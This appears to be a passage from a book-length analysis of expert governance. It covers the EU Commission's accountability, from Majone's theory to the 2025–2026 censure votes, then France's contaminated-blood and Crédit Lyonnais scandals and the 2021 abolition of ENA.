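Majone gave the most influential justification for leaving such powers to non-majoritarian institutions, which are public bodies with their own powers that are neither elected nor directly run by elected politicians. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), he argued that democracies need these bodies because elected governments have trouble making believable promises.

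Suppose two countries agree to stop subsidising their shipyards, which would save each of them €100 million a year. Shortly before an election, one government learns that a shipyard in a marginal constituency will close without help. It now has more to gain from rescuing the yard than from keeping its promise. The other government expects this, so it keeps its own subsidies, and both countries go on paying. If they let the Commission forbid the subsidies, the promise becomes believable, because commissioners don't need votes in shipbuilding towns. If elected politicians controlled the Commission's decisions directly, the original problem would return.

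Majone also had to explain why voters should accept politicians' decision to delegate. *The rise of the regulatory state in Europe* (Majone 1994) argues that regulation should only correct market failures, such as monopoly, pollution and buyers' lack of information. A policy that corrects one can be Pareto-efficient, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. If nobody loses, voters don't have to decide who should, and experts can look for the best solution. Redistribution takes from some people to give to others, so Majone left it to social policy and elected majorities.

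Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, recommended making experts more accountable, rather than reducing their independence or increasing the role of party politics. In practice this means giving them narrow tasks, requiring them to publish their reasons, holding them to professional standards and letting courts review their decisions. He added that most European voters wanted economic integration without political union, so they could hardly complain about the lack of European politics.

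By 2014 Majone had largely stopped believing that the Commission met these conditions. The European Central Bank has one main task, keeping prices stable, so anyone can judge its performance by the inflation figures. The Commission had acquired so many tasks that nobody could easily tell whether it was doing well. The euro crisis then gave it a role in overseeing national budgets, which are mainly about redistribution. Governments using the euro must send the Commission their draft budgets by 15 October, usually before their own parliaments have voted on them. In 2011 a committee of the German parliament saw Ireland's budget plans before the Irish parliament did. Majone called the likely result a democratic "default", something worse than a democratic deficit.

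### Moravcsik, Follesdal and Hix

Critics who say the EU has a democratic deficit mean that voters have too little control over its decisions. Moravcsik thought these critics were comparing the EU with an ideal democracy instead of real ones. National democracies also give power to central banks, courts and prosecutors, and the EU specialises in the kind of work these bodies do.

He gave three reasons for insulating such officials from elections. Most citizens have no time to study technical questions, and minorities need protection from majorities. The third reason is that a small group with a lot at stake, such as an industry that wants tariffs, can win over politicians more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. On this view, the EU may represent the majority better because it is less democratic in the narrow sense.

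Moravcsik also thought the EU had little freedom to abuse its position. It could barely tax, had no police force or army, and needed broad agreement to pass laws among governments that answered to their own voters. He doubted that voters would take more interest in the EU if they had more say in it, since the issues that mattered most to them, such as health care, education, crime, pensions and taxes, were still mainly national responsibilities.

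Some of these limits are weaker now. After the pandemic the EU borrowed to fund a recovery programme of up to €750 billion, which would have seemed very unlikely in 2002. But every government had to approve the borrowing, as Moravcsik's account would predict.

In *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006), the Norwegian philosopher Andreas Follesdal and the British political scientist Simon Hix replied to both men. They set out the usual charge in five parts: European integration strengthens governments at the expense of national parliaments; the European Parliament is too weak; European elections are really about national politics; the institutions are too distant for voters to understand; and policy drifts away from what voters want. They conceded much of the last part, since EU policies may be fairly close to the average European voter's views.

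Follesdal and Hix's main objection was that good results don't make a system democratic. A kind ruler may give people what they want, but the people cannot ensure that the next one will. Follesdal and Hix also argued that people form their opinions partly by hearing rival parties argue. If no party offers a different plan for the single market, it is not surprising that few voters care about it. Moravcsik had therefore treated voters' lack of interest, which was a consequence of weak competition, as a reason not to have competition. Without a recognised opposition inside the EU, people who dislike its policies have little choice but to oppose the EU itself.

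They agreed with Majone that independent bodies could apply food safety standards or decide property disputes. But they saw a continuum, with such questions at one end and farm subsidies at the other. Most market rules fall in between because they correct market failures but also create losers. For these rules, they wanted candidates for Commission president to compete for the post and publish programmes before the European elections.

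The parties tried this in 2014 by naming lead candidates. The winning party's candidate, Jean-Claude Juncker, became Commission president, but turnout stayed at about 43%. Turnout rose to 51% in 2019, but national leaders then passed over all the lead candidates and chose Ursula von der Leyen. She stood as a lead candidate in 2024, when turnout hardly changed. These elections are a poor test of the proposal, since voters had little reason to believe their choice would count.

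### Efficiency and redistribution in a single formula

The first version of the car regulation, from 2009, makes it possible to test Majone's distinction. It aimed to bring average emissions from new cars down to 130 grams per kilometre, but it gave heavier cars a higher limit:

permitted grams = 130 + 0.0457 × (mass in kilograms − 1,372)

A car weighing 1,672 kilograms could emit 143.7 grams, and one weighing 1,072 kilograms could emit only 116.3. If manufacturers sold equal numbers of both, the average would be 130 grams, the same as under a flat limit of 130 for every car. In this example, the number 0.0457 therefore changed who had to make the cuts but not the effect on the climate. At the later penalty of €95 a gram, the extra 13.7 grams allowed for the heavier car were worth about €1,300.

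German companies made many heavy cars, while French and Italian companies made more small ones. Their governments argued over the slope of the line, which was almost purely a question of who should bear the cost. The average of 130 grams did correct a market failure, as Majone wanted, but even that figure involved a judgement about how much drivers should pay to limit climate change.

The regulation therefore contains both kinds of decision, and Majone's distinction works better for individual clauses than for whole policies. The Commission could safely update the 1,372-kilogram figure as the average car became heavier or lighter, and the law gave it that task. Elected politicians had to settle the slope, and they did. But Follesdal and Hix's criticism applies to that part of the process, because the contest was between governments defending their car industries, and no European voter could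 choose between parties favouring a steep or a flat line.

### The Pfizer messages

Several bodies can demand explanations from the Commission, and one case involved all of them. In April 2021 *The New York Times* reported that von der Leyen had exchanged text messages with Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, while the EU was negotiating to buy up to 1.8 billion vaccine doses. A journalist asked to see the messages, and the Commission replied that it had found none.

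The European Ombudsman, whom Parliament elects to investigate complaints about EU bodies, found in 2022 that the Commission had not asked the president's staff to look for the messages. She called this maladministration, but an Ombudsman can only make recommendations. That September the European Court of Auditors reported that it had asked for information about the president's part in the early negotiations and received none.

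*The New York Times* and its reporter Matina Stevi took the Commission to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. On 14 May 2025, four years after the first report, the judges annulled the Commission's refusal to release the messages. The newspaper had produced enough evidence that the messages had existed, so the Commission could not simply say it didn't have them. It had to explain credibly where it had searched and whether someone had deleted the messages or the president had changed her phone. The judges did not rule on the vaccine contract itself, and they could not recover lost messages.

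Courts are a stronger check on formal decisions, where the Commission has to keep a file. Intel contested a €1.06 billion fine imposed in 2009 and finally won in 2024, 15 years later, because the judges found the Commission's economic analysis flawed.

### From Santer to the censure votes of 2025 and 2026

Parliament has the strongest penalty, a vote of censure that forces all the commissioners to resign. A tenth of the members can propose one. To pass, it needs both two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720. The second condition prevents a small group from removing the Commission when few members are present.

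No censure motion has ever passed, but the threat of one led to the resignation of the Commission under Jacques Santer. In December 1998 Parliament refused to approve the Commission's management of the 1996 budget. Around the same time Paul van Buitenen, a Commission auditor, gave members of Parliament a file on fraud and favouritism, and his superiors suspended him on reduced pay. A censure motion failed in January 1999 by 293 votes to 232, but Parliament and the Commission agreed to let five independent experts investigate.

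The experts reported on 15 March. They found that Édith Cresson had given her dentist a well-paid post for which he was not qualified, and that commissioners had lost control of their departments. They wrote that it was becoming "difficult to find anyone who has even the slightest sense of responsibility". After this, the largest party in Parliament was ready to vote for censure, and the whole Commission resigned that night. Parliament never censured the Commission, but the threat of censure worked once outsiders had access to the files, much as Weber expected of a right of enquiry.

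The Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that Cresson had broken her obligations, but let her keep her full pension. Later treaties allowed the president to make an individual commissioner resign. In 2012 the health commissioner, John Dalli, left after an investigation into contacts with the tobacco industry. He denied wrongdoing and said the president, José Manuel Barroso, had forced him out.

Von der Leyen's Commission faced four censure votes in just over six months. The last column gives the number of votes each motion needed, counting only votes for and against as votes cast.

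| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 175 | 360 | 18 | 361 |
| 9 October 2025, from the right | 179 | 378 | 37 | 372 |
| 9 October 2025, from the left | 133 | 383 | 78 | 361 |
| 22 January 2026 | 165 | 390 | 10 | 370 |

The first motion was partly about the Pfizer messages. It had no chance of passing, but according to *Von der Leyen preživjela glasanje o povjerenju* (Trubić Macan, 2025), the debate exposed growing discontent among the parties that normally support the Commission. The October motions criticised the Commission's trade agreements, and the left also attacked its inaction over Gaza. Von der Leyen replied that the motions served Vladimir Putin's aim of dividing Europe (Telegraf.news, *Фон дер Ляйен получила сразу два вотума доверия Европарламента за один день*).

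The January motion opposed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. In EUobserver's *Fourth bid to censure von der Leyen in European Parliament fails* (2026), a Green group official complains that members were using a serious tool "every other month" to get into the headlines. An Irish liberal asked who would negotiate with President Trump if Parliament dismissed the Commission. Censure is hard to use because it removes all 27 commissioners at once, with no successors ready. It also leaves the permanent officials in place.

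Mediafax's *Parlamentul European respinge moțiunea de cenzură împotriva Ursulei von der Leyen* reports that, the day before the censure vote, members asked the Court of Justice for an opinion on the Mercosur agreement, a request that could delay it. This addressed their complaint about Mercosur more precisely than the motion of censure did.

Parliament is less demanding about the Commission's handling of money than it was in 1998. The auditors gave an adverse opinion on EU spending for every year from 2019 to 2023 because too many payments broke the rules, but Parliament still approved the Commission's management of the budget each time.

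### One elite or many

Permanent officials enter through competitions that the European Personnel Selection Office runs for all the EU institutions. Candidates must know at least two official languages and take tests of reasoning and knowledge of the EU. Successful candidates join a reserve list, from which each department interviews and chooses its own staff, so a high rank doesn't bring a particular post as it does in France. Some wait a long time for an offer or never get one.

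The top posts are more political. The commissioners appoint the directors-general, who run the departments, and try to balance nationalities among them, though no post is reserved for any one country. Working in a commissioner's cabinet helps an official's career, as it does in Paris. In February 2018 the commissioners made Martin Selmayr, the head of Juncker's cabinet, deputy secretary-general and, minutes later, secretary-general, the Commission's highest official. Parliament described this as a "coup-like action", and the Ombudsman found four instances of maladministration. Selmayr stayed in the post until the summer of 2019, when a new president was about to take over.

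Officials' later careers also resemble the French pattern, on a smaller scale. For two years after leaving, officials must ask permission before taking a new job, and former senior officials normally may not lobby their old colleagues in the first year. Barroso joined Goldman Sachs in 2016, 20 months after his presidency ended and two months after the waiting period for commissioners expired. An ethics committee criticised his judgement but found that he had broken no rule.

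These officials have secure jobs and share an employer, but they have much less in common than the members of a French corps. They come from 27 countries and hundreds of universities, and most worked elsewhere before joining. Many studied at the College of Europe in Bruges, but the college doesn't control entry to the Commission as Polytechnique does for the Corps des Mines. The political scientist Liesbet Hooghe interviewed more than a hundred senior Commission officials in the 1990s and found that they disagreed about how much power the EU should have and how far it should regulate markets. Their views depended more on their home countries and earlier careers than on how long they had worked in Brussels.

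Officials also differ by department. Competition lawyers want to stop subsidies that their colleagues in agriculture or industry may want to allow. The Commission therefore looks more like several specialised elites than a single one, although they all share an interest in keeping the Commission's right to propose laws.

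## What happened when French experts failed: contaminated blood and Crédit Lyonnais

The French transfusion service gave patients blood products contaminated with HIV, and the state-owned bank Crédit Lyonnais expanded so recklessly that taxpayers had to rescue it. Investigators eventually obtained the files in both cases, whereas critics of the European Commission often struggled to get the facts. But few of the people involved in either scandal received a real penalty.

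### Early warnings about the blood supply

In the mid-1980s, 163 separately run centres collected about four million blood donations a year in France. Some of the blood went to accident and surgery patients, and some into medicines for about 5,000 haemophiliacs, whose blood doesn't clot properly. Manufacturers made these medicines, called concentrates, by mixing plasma from thousands of donors. A single infected donation could contaminate the whole mixture, as Canada's Krever Commission explained. Heating a concentrate could inactivate HIV. Red blood cells can't survive this heating, so transfusion patients depended on careful donor selection and, from 1985, on a test.

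Le Monde's 1999 supplement on the affair, *Trois ministres en procès*, traces the warnings back to January 1983, when an American medical journal advised doctors to return to single-donor products. Few French doctors or haemophiliacs wanted to give up the convenience of concentrates. On 20 June the director general of health, Jacques Roux, told blood centres to turn away donors from groups at high risk of AIDS. Most centres applied the instruction badly, and some went on collecting in prisons, where many inmates injected drugs.

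In January 1984 the head of the prison administration, Myriam Ezratty, told prison governors that large prisons could collect blood more often. Government inspectors later found that prisons had supplied 0.37% of donations but caused a quarter of the infections. On those figures, a prison donation was about 90 times as likely to infect someone as a donation from elsewhere.

The case for heating concentrates was strong by the end of 1984. The American haemophilia foundation recommended it in October, while admitting that nobody had yet proved it worked against AIDS, and *The Lancet* took a similar view in December. But the Centre national de transfusion sanguine (CNTS) in Paris, the only French body allowed to import concentrates, kept imports low because national policy favoured French blood. It was also building a factory without heat-treatment equipment. In January 1985 its head of research,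 Jean-Pierre Allain, told its director, Michel Garretta, that 47% of French haemophiliacs had already tested positive for HIV.

On 12 March Jean-Baptiste Brunet, an epidemiologist in Roux's department, wrote that all products made from the pooled blood of Parisian donors were probably contaminated. Roux sent the note to Claude Weisselberg, an adviser to the junior health minister, Edmond Hervé, and added only the word "Vu" (seen). The ministry therefore had the essential information more than four months before screening became compulsory.

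### The delay to the American test

The American company Abbott applied on 11 February 1985 to sell its screening test in France, and its French competitor, Diagnostics Pasteur, applied on 28 February. An expert at the national health laboratory had some reason for caution, because Abbott had tested a small sample and about 3% of its results were false positives. But on 25 April the laboratory's director, Robert Netter, told Weisselberg that he could not delay Abbott much longer without risking a case before the Conseil d'État for abuse of power.

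Four days later Louis Schweitzer, a finance inspector and chief of staff to Prime Minister Laurent Fabius, passed Fabius a note from an industry adviser whom Diagnostics Pasteur had lobbied heavily. Schweitzer added that he was convinced the state should not spend 200 to 400 million francs a year on screening, and asked what each life saved would cost.

It was reasonable to ask whether screening was worth its cost, and a rough answer was possible. Fabius later told parliament that screening would protect several hundred people a year from AIDS. If it protected 300 people and cost 200 million francs, that was about 670,000 francs per person. The compensation fund that parliament created in 1991 offered victims up to two million francs each.

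François Gros, Fabius's scientific adviser, chaired a meeting of advisers and officials from several ministries at the prime minister's office on 9 May. Weisselberg said nobody had proved that general screening would benefit public health. The social affairs ministry did not want health insurance to pay for it, and the finance ministry shared its concern. The industry ministry warned that Abbott wanted to eliminate its French rival. The prime minister's staff then asked the laboratory to hold Abbott's application "for some time". Fabius later said he had not seen the minutes, and the social affairs minister, Georgina Dufoix, said she had not known about the meeting.

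Hervé said he had wanted to announce screening at a medical congress on 22 May, but the prime minister's staff apparently objected. On 14 June he urged Dufoix to accept screening, partly because he feared a press campaign. Fabius announced it in parliament on 19 June. The laboratory approved Diagnostics Pasteur's French test on about 21 June and Abbott's American test on 24 July, though *French Litigation over HIV and Blood*, a text in the files of Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry, dates the American approval to 25 July. Abbott had waited over five months for approval, and Diagnostics Pasteur less than four.

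France made screening compulsory on 1 August. The United States had started in March, and Britain and West Germany started in October.

### Selling unheated concentrates

On 7 May Garretta wrote to the health authorities that a three-month delay would mean the deaths of five to ten haemophiliacs. He proposed supplying heated products by July. According to an internal CNTS note from the same day, the centre would first have to distribute its entire contaminated stock. At a meeting in late May he said all the centre's batches were probably contaminated, and it was up to the authorities to forbid their sale and accept the financial consequences.

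On 20 June the official advisory committee on transfusion accepted a transition period for unheated products until 1 October. A ministerial order of 23 July put this into effect by ending health insurance payments for the products from that date, but did not ban them. Roux's department did not order checks on the remaining stocks until 2 October. The investigating judges later held Dufoix responsible for the July order and criticised Hervé's part in preparing it.

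Le Monde reported in 1999 that 1,799 transfusion patients and 582 haemophiliacs had developed AIDS, and that three quarters of them had died. Perhaps another 2,000 people had HIV but not AIDS, which brings the total to nearly 4,400 infections. Time gave the same total and blamed all the infections on the delay in 1985, but many patients caught the virus before anyone could test for it. A court-appointed expert estimated in 1998 that earlier action could have prevented nearly 300 infections in 1985.

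### From the 1992 convictions to the end of the case

In October 1992 a Paris court convicted Garretta and Allain of deceiving customers about the quality of a product, and Roux of failing to help people in danger. An appeal court upheld all three convictions. In 1993 the Conseil d'État held the state liable for infections between 22 November 1984 and 20 October 1985, so taxpayers also had to compensate victims.

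Trying the ministers was much harder. Only the Haute Cour de justice, a court of 24 members of parliament, could try ministers for crimes committed in office (Jolibois, 1992, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission élue spécialement*). Both houses first had to vote for an investigation. They did in December 1992, after Fabius asked to be included, but in February 1993 the investigating judges ruled that the time limit for prosecution had passed.

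Parliament amended the constitution that July to create the Cour de justice de la République. Anyone can now file a complaint against a minister. A panel of senior judges from the Cour de cassation, the Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes decides whether to take it up, and three judges from the Cour de cassation investigate. Six deputies, six senators and three professional judges then try the case.

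Unusually, nobody in the courtroom argued for a conviction at the new court's first trial, in February 1999. Victims could not take part as parties to the case, and the public prosecutor, Jean-François Burgelin, had twice asked the investigators to drop the charges. According to Le Monde's *Procès du sang : l’énorme malentendu*, the prosecution then asked for all three ministers to be acquitted, because the proceedings confused political with criminal responsibility.

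| Person | Position in 1985 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Michel Garretta | Director, CNTS | Four years in prison and a fine of 500,000 francs |
| Jean-Pierre Allain | Head of research, CNTS | Four years in prison, two of them suspended |
| Jacques Roux | Director general of health | Four years, suspended |
| Edmond Hervé | Junior health minister | Convicted, no penalty |
| Georgina Dufoix | Social affairs minister | Acquitted |
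| Laurent Fabius | Prime minister | Acquitted |
| Schweitzer, Gros, Weisselberg | Ministerial advisers | Charges dismissed before trial |

The sentences for the first three are those from the 1992 trial. Le Monde's *Sang : Fabius et Dufoix relaxés, Hervé condamné* reported that the judges in 1999 accepted that Fabius had helped speed up the decision on screening. The investigating judges had instead accused him of putting the interests of Diagnostics Pasteur first. The files give some support to both views, since his staff slowed down the American test in May and he overcame the ministries' objections in June. Hervé's conviction covered only two victims. The Independent reported that the court acquitted Dufoix but reprimanded her for incompetence.

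A separate investigation covered 30 advisers, officials and doctors, including Schweitzer. The Paris appeal court dismissed the charges in July 2002, and the Cour de cassation closed the case on 18 June 2003, according to Grands Avocats' *Affaire du sang contaminé*. The World Socialist Web Site (2003) attributed the decision largely to a 2000 law introduced by Senator Pierre Fauchon. Under that law, someone who indirectly contributes to an unintended death is guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave risk they must have known about. Fauchon had signed the Senate proposal to prosecute the three ministers in 1992.

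The affair did little harm to Schweitzer's career. He joined Renault in 1986, ran it from 1992 to 2005 and then chaired France's anti-discrimination authority. Fabius was Speaker of the National Assembly when he went on trial, and later became foreign minister and president of the Constitutional Council.

Michel Setbon, a researcher who spoke at the École de Paris du management, argued that the press and court accounts did not match the facts. He had studied the period before it became a scandal. His objection is partly fair, because people judging these decisions after 1991 knew how deadly HIV was, while 87% of French doctors surveyed in September 1985 thought the fear of AIDS was exaggerated. The objection is a much weaker defence of those who kept selling concentrates after May 1985, since they had said in writing that the products were contaminated.

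### How Crédit Lyonnais grew and collapsed

Jean-Yves Haberer became chairman of Crédit Lyonnais in 1988. He was a finance inspector who had headed the Treasury, the finance ministry department that represented the state as owner of the bank. He wanted the bank to compete across Europe and own large stakes in French industry. The bank bought foreign banks, lent heavily to property developers and financed an Italian businessman's purchase of the Hollywood studio MGM. By the early 1990s it was one of the largest banks in Europe.

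Then property prices fell and many borrowers couldn't repay. The bank lost about 1.8 billion francs in 1992, 6.9 billion in 1993 and 12.1 billion in 1994. The government replaced Haberer in November 1993 but put him in charge of Crédit National, another state-influenced bank, then removed him from that post a few months later.

Several of the people supervising Haberer came from his own corps. Jean-Claude Trichet headed the Treasury from 1987 to 1993. Jacques de Larosière, who had headed it before Haberer, was governor of the Banque de France and chaired the commission that supervised banks. Trichet also sat on that commission. The Treasury therefore helped choose the bank's strategy as its owner, while the Treasury's director helped judge whether the bank was sound.

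The main rescue began with an agreement between the state and the bank on 5 April 1995. Jean-Pierre Aubert, who chaired the Consortium de réalisation (CDR), the clean-up company, described it at an Assemblée nationale hearing. Crédit Lyonnais transferred assets worth €28.3 billion to the CDR, which paid €18.8 billion for them with a loan from a new public body. If the CDR bought a building for €100 million and could only sell it for €40 million, the state bore the €60 million loss and the interest on the loan.

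Estimates of the total cost depend on what they include. According to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale, the Cour des comptes put it at about €20 billion in 2000, or roughly €330 for each person in France. This figure did not deduct the €2.2 billion that the state received in 2002 for its last shares in the bank. It may also overstate the bank's cost by including other rescues. A copy of the audit report published by Vie publique gives a cost of over 130 billion francs, also about €20 billion, for all the state's rescues of financial companies, including an insurer and a property lender.

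Another government answer to the Assemblée nationale gave a loss of €11.1 billion on the sale of the bad assets, excluding financing costs. VOA's *France National Bank Chief Found Not Guilty of Fraud* (2003) gave $33 billion, or about €28 billion at the exchange rate of the time, so it may be the value of the assets transferred to the CDR, much of which the state recovered. The best estimate for Crédit Lyonnais alone is probably between €11 billion and €20 billion.

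### The 2003 verdicts

Haberer, Trichet, de Larosière and six others went on trial in January 2003 over Crédit Lyonnais's accounts for the early 1990s. The prosecution argued that managers had hidden losses with the approval of the Treasury and the central bank. Marlowe's *Trial pitches Trichet against Credit Lyonnais chiefs* describes the managers and the state's representatives as two camps blaming each other.

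The best evidence against Trichet was a note he wrote to the finance minister in 1993. According to DW's *French Bank Chief Goes on Trial*, he wrote that publishing a larger loss would have meant breaching European solvency rules. His lawyers replied that he didn't know the bank's finances precisely and had no power to decide what it published. The note shows that he was thinking about what a more honest figure might cost the state, but it doesn't prove that he ordered false accounts.

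On 18 June 2003, the day the blood case against the advisers ended, the court convicted Haberer and two former managing directors. The Irish Times' *Trichet cleared of wrongdoing* reported that they received fines and suspended prison sentences. The judges acquitted the other six defendants, including Trichet, for whom prosecutors had wanted a ten-month sentence. The prosecutor did not appeal against the acquittals of Trichet and de Larosière, and Trichet became president of the European Central Bank that November.

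The clean-up later brought another minister before the Cour de justice de la République (CJR). The CDR had inherited a dispute with the businessman Bernard Tapie over the bank's sale of his stake in Adidas. In 2008 a private arbitration panel awarded him about €400 million, and the finance minister, Christine Lagarde, decided not to challenge the award. The CJR's *Ordonnance de renvoi de Christine Lagarde devant la CJR* (2016) records that a Paris appeal court cancelled it in 2015. In December 2016 the CJR found Lagarde guilty of negligence but, as with Hervé, imposed no penalty. Bills introduced under presidents Hollande and Macron to abolish the CJR never passed.

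### Why so few people were punished

In both cases the courts mainly punished the people closest to the product, such as Garretta, whose centre sold the blood concentrates, and Haberer, whose team produced the bank's accounts. Criminal courts have to connect a person's act with a particular offence, which is easier when that person sold a product or signed a document. Schweitzer, who wrote an opinion on a memo, and Trichet, who wrote a note to his minister, could influence a decision without formally taking it.

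Protection by the corps does not fully explain the verdicts. Haberer and Trichet were both finance inspectors, but the court convicted Haberer and acquitted Trichet. In the blood affair, the finance inspectors escaped trial, while the convicted men Garretta, Allain and Roux were doctors outside the grands corps. But Gros and Weisselberg, who were also scientists or doctors, escaped trial too, so distance from the patients explains these outcomes better than corps membership does.

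Shared membership may have weakened the supervision of Crédit Lyonnais, but this is harder to prove. Trichet and de Larosière may have trusted Haberer too much because they knew him and had held the same job. However, finance inspectors also ran BNP and Société Générale during those years, under the same supervisors, and neither bank suffered comparable losses. The Treasury's conflict of interest could have caused lax supervision by itself, since reporting the bank's losses would have forced the state to find new capital. Researchers could look for a separate effect of the corps by comparing how the Treasury treated state-owned companies run by finance inspectors with how it treated those run by outsiders.

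The Inspection générale des finances also helped examine the aftermath. An Assemblée nationale committee report on the CDR has an annex about carrying out the corps's recommendations. Its inspectors understand bad loans, so their involvement made sense, but it gave people outside the finance ministry little independent help in judging what had gone wrong.

Elected ministers did not do much better. Hervé and Fabius forced a decision on screening once the press began to ask questions, and the advisers probably would not have acted as quickly on their own. But no minister stopped the prison collections or banned unheated concentrates. Successive governments also supported Haberer's expansion and used his bank to help state-owned industry. Fabius was also a member of the Conseil d'État, so politicians and the corps were not always separate groups.

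In both affairs, senior people received warnings before the worst damage was done, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the failures. Brunet, Allain and Garretta all put their warnings in writing, but no one had a duty to act on them regardless of expense. Garretta waited for the authorities to forbid him to sell, the authorities waited for their committees, and the prime minister's staff asked for more detailed opinions.

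### Britain's infected blood scandal

Britain has no grands corps, but its health service also infected haemophiliacs with HIV. The Infected Blood Inquiry, led by the former judge Brian Langstaff, reported in May 2024 that doctors, the blood services and successive governments had failed to put patients' safety first, and that officials had hidden much of the truth. More than 30,000 people had caught HIV or hepatitis, mostly hepatitis C, from blood or blood products, and about 3,000 had died. About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders had caught HIV, compared with about 1,200 in France.

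The failure to protect haemophiliacs was therefore not peculiar to the French elite. But France had 13 times as many AIDS cases from ordinary transfusions as Britain, according to Le Monde, although Britain introduced screening two months later. The difference probably came largely from where French centres collected blood, including prisons. The trials of 1992 and 1999 focused on concentrates and the American test, and nobody was jailed over the collection of blood in prisons.

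Britain was slower to compensate its victims fully. France created its fund for HIV victims in 1991. British governments had made limited payments since the late 1980s, but parliament created the Infected Blood Compensation Authority only in 2024, and the government set aside £11.8 billion for it. The French penalties were limited, but they went further than those in Britain, where prosecutors have not put any minister or senior official on trial over the affair.

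### Separating producers, owners and supervisors

A law of January 1993 created a national blood agency, a system for tracing infections back to donors, and a medicines agency outside the health ministry. Parliament separated the manufacture of plasma products from blood collection, so the people selling the products no longer worked for the body that collected the blood. In 1998 it created agencies for disease surveillance, food safety and health product safety. A single public body, the Établissement français du sang, took over blood collection in 2000.

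A separate agency can still fail. Doctors prescribed Mediator, a diabetes drug that many patients took to lose weight, until 2009, despite years of growing evidence that it damaged heart valves. In 2021 a Paris court convicted both the manufacturer, Servier, and the medicines agency, fining the agency €303,000 for acting too slowly. A criminal court could now punish the agency itself, though taxpayers paid the fine.

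In banking, the state privatised Crédit Lyonnais in 1999. In 2004 it moved the management of its remaining companies to a dedicated shareholding agency, which began inside the Treasury and became fully separate only in 2010. The European Central Bank began directly supervising France's largest banks in November 2014, so a French Treasury director no longer helps to supervise a bank while acting as its owner.

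## What the French reform of 2021 changed

France's blood and banking scandals led to new agencies, but the schools and corps that supplied senior officials stayed much as they were. In 2021 President Emmanuel Macron's government abolished ENA and began closing most of the administrative corps, but it kept the engineers' corps.

### Why the reform came in 2021

The yellow vest protests began in November 2018 over a fuel tax and grew into a wider revolt against a government that many protesters considered remote. In April 2019 Macron, who had gone from ENA to the Inspection des finances, promised to abolish the school.

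Earlier attempts at reform had failed. Nicolas Sarkozy announced in 2008 that he would end ENA's exit ranking, but the school was still using it when he left office in 2012. Marcel Pochard, a former head of the civil service directorate, thinks the ranking lasted because people considered it the least bad solution (2023, in *La fin de l'ENA et la réforme de la haute fonction publique*). In February 2020 the lawyer Frédéric Thiriez proposed replacing ENA with a school for both administrators and engineers. According to a summary on Vie publique, students would spend most of a six-month common course in the field, and there would be no exit ranking. The pandemic began within weeks, and the government did not adopt his plan.

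Macron returned to the subject in April 2021, a year before the next presidential election. Pochard criticizes him for imposing the reform from above and preparing it in secret, despite the doubts of several ministers. Pochard accepts that Macron probably wanted to look like a reformer, but points out that people had been attacking the corps for decades. Because the government presented the abolition as the most important part of the reform, many officials concluded that it simply wanted to destroy something.

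### The measures and their dates

The government adopted the reform on 2 June 2021 as an ordinance, a text that changes the law with parliament's prior permission. An official 2021 guide, *Réforme de la haute fonction publique* (transformation.gouv.fr), gives most of the timetable.

| Measure | When it took effect |
|---|---|
| INSP replaces ENA | 1 January 2022 |
| ENA's ordinary graduates, the civil administrators, become state administrators | 1 January 2022 |
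| The inspectorates, prefects and diplomats stop recruiting to their own corps | In stages during 2022 and 2023 |
| INSP students can no longer go straight to the Conseil d'État or the Cour des comptes | Students leaving from 2023 |
| Employers choose students, and the exit ranking ends | Decree of 25 January 2023; apparently first used for the class that left in January 2026 |

The new corps of state administrators includes almost everyone ENA used to train. The Inspection des finances still exists as a service, but its new inspectors belong to the new corps and hold their posts for a fixed term. An inspector who joined the old corps in 2015 could choose to stay in it and keep the right to return after a secondment, whereas one appointed in 2026 has to find another post when the term ends, or go back to the new corps until they find one.

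The Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes kept their own corps because they act as courts and need independence from ministers. Candidates must now work in the administration for several years before joining, and members must work elsewhere again before promotion to the highest grade. The government began moving students towards ministries before ENA closed. In 2021 it cut first posts in the courts and inspectorates from 30 to 22 and offered 56 in ministries. The social affairs ministries could take 11 graduates, up from six the year before.

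In 2021 the government said in its guide that the ranking would stay because it was neutral and protected against co-optation, and Localtis (2021) reported the same plan. But a report on setting up INSP, published by Vie publique, argued that the ranking dominated the training, and less than two years after the ordinance the government replaced the ranking with a matching procedure.

Suppose a student named Nadia finishes third in her class and wants a post at the Treasury. Under the old system, only the two students ranked above her could take it first, and the Treasury had to accept whoever chose it. Now the Treasury reads the applicants' files, interviews some applicants and makes its own choice. The change is meant to let it choose a student who knows more about finance, but it may also choose one whose internship supervisor is an old friend of the recruiter.

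In November 2025 most of the class of 2024–2026 signed an open letter comparing the procedure to a return to the Ancien Régime. They complained of arbitrary preselection and interviews that only confirmed a choice already made. INSP's director called these claims excessive, but when she left in January 2026 the ministry asked her successor, Jérôme Filippini, to improve the procedure, according to Imaz Press Réunion's *L'ancien préfet de La Réunion Jérôme Filippini, nommé directeur de l'INSP (ex-ENA)*.

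In June 2026 finance ministry officials told the unions that they would make the students' files less anonymous. CGT Finances' *Compte-rendu réunion technique* (2026) reports that students will be able to say more about their careers, and that the files will show their sex, to help ministries meet their targets for promoting women. Students will be able to make a better case for themselves, but employers will also find it easier to recognise them.

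### Why the engineers kept their corps

The new corps took in only officials who came through ENA, so it excluded the engineers. Jean Castex, then prime minister, asked for a separate report on the four technical grands corps: the Mines, the Ponts, the armaments engineers and the administrators of INSEE, the national statistics institute. Together they had about 5,000 members. The options he offered were to keep the four corps, merge them into one corps of state engineers, or move their members into the corps of state administrators.

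Berger, Guillou and Lavenir based *Réforme de la haute fonction publique* (January 2022) on more than a hundred interviews. Like Canepa and Folz, they argued that a state that buys and regulates technology needs capable engineers of its own. They found that the corps recruited excellent people, but from too narrow a group, and no longer met the state's needs well.

Their main proposal was to manage engineers by field of competence. Each of seven fields would have a senior manager who would forecast the skills needed and look after careers. Two specialists in the same field would have the same manager, even if one belonged to the Mines and the other to the Ponts. This would have taken much of the work of placing members away from the corps.

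Berger and colleagues also wanted to open recruitment:

- One external competition for all graduate engineers would replace the routes reserved for particular schools.
- Every corps would recruit people with doctorates and give them credit for their experience.
- A new route would admit people with at least seven years of professional experience.
- Grant holders from a special preparatory course would get 15% of the places at Polytechnique and in the external competition.
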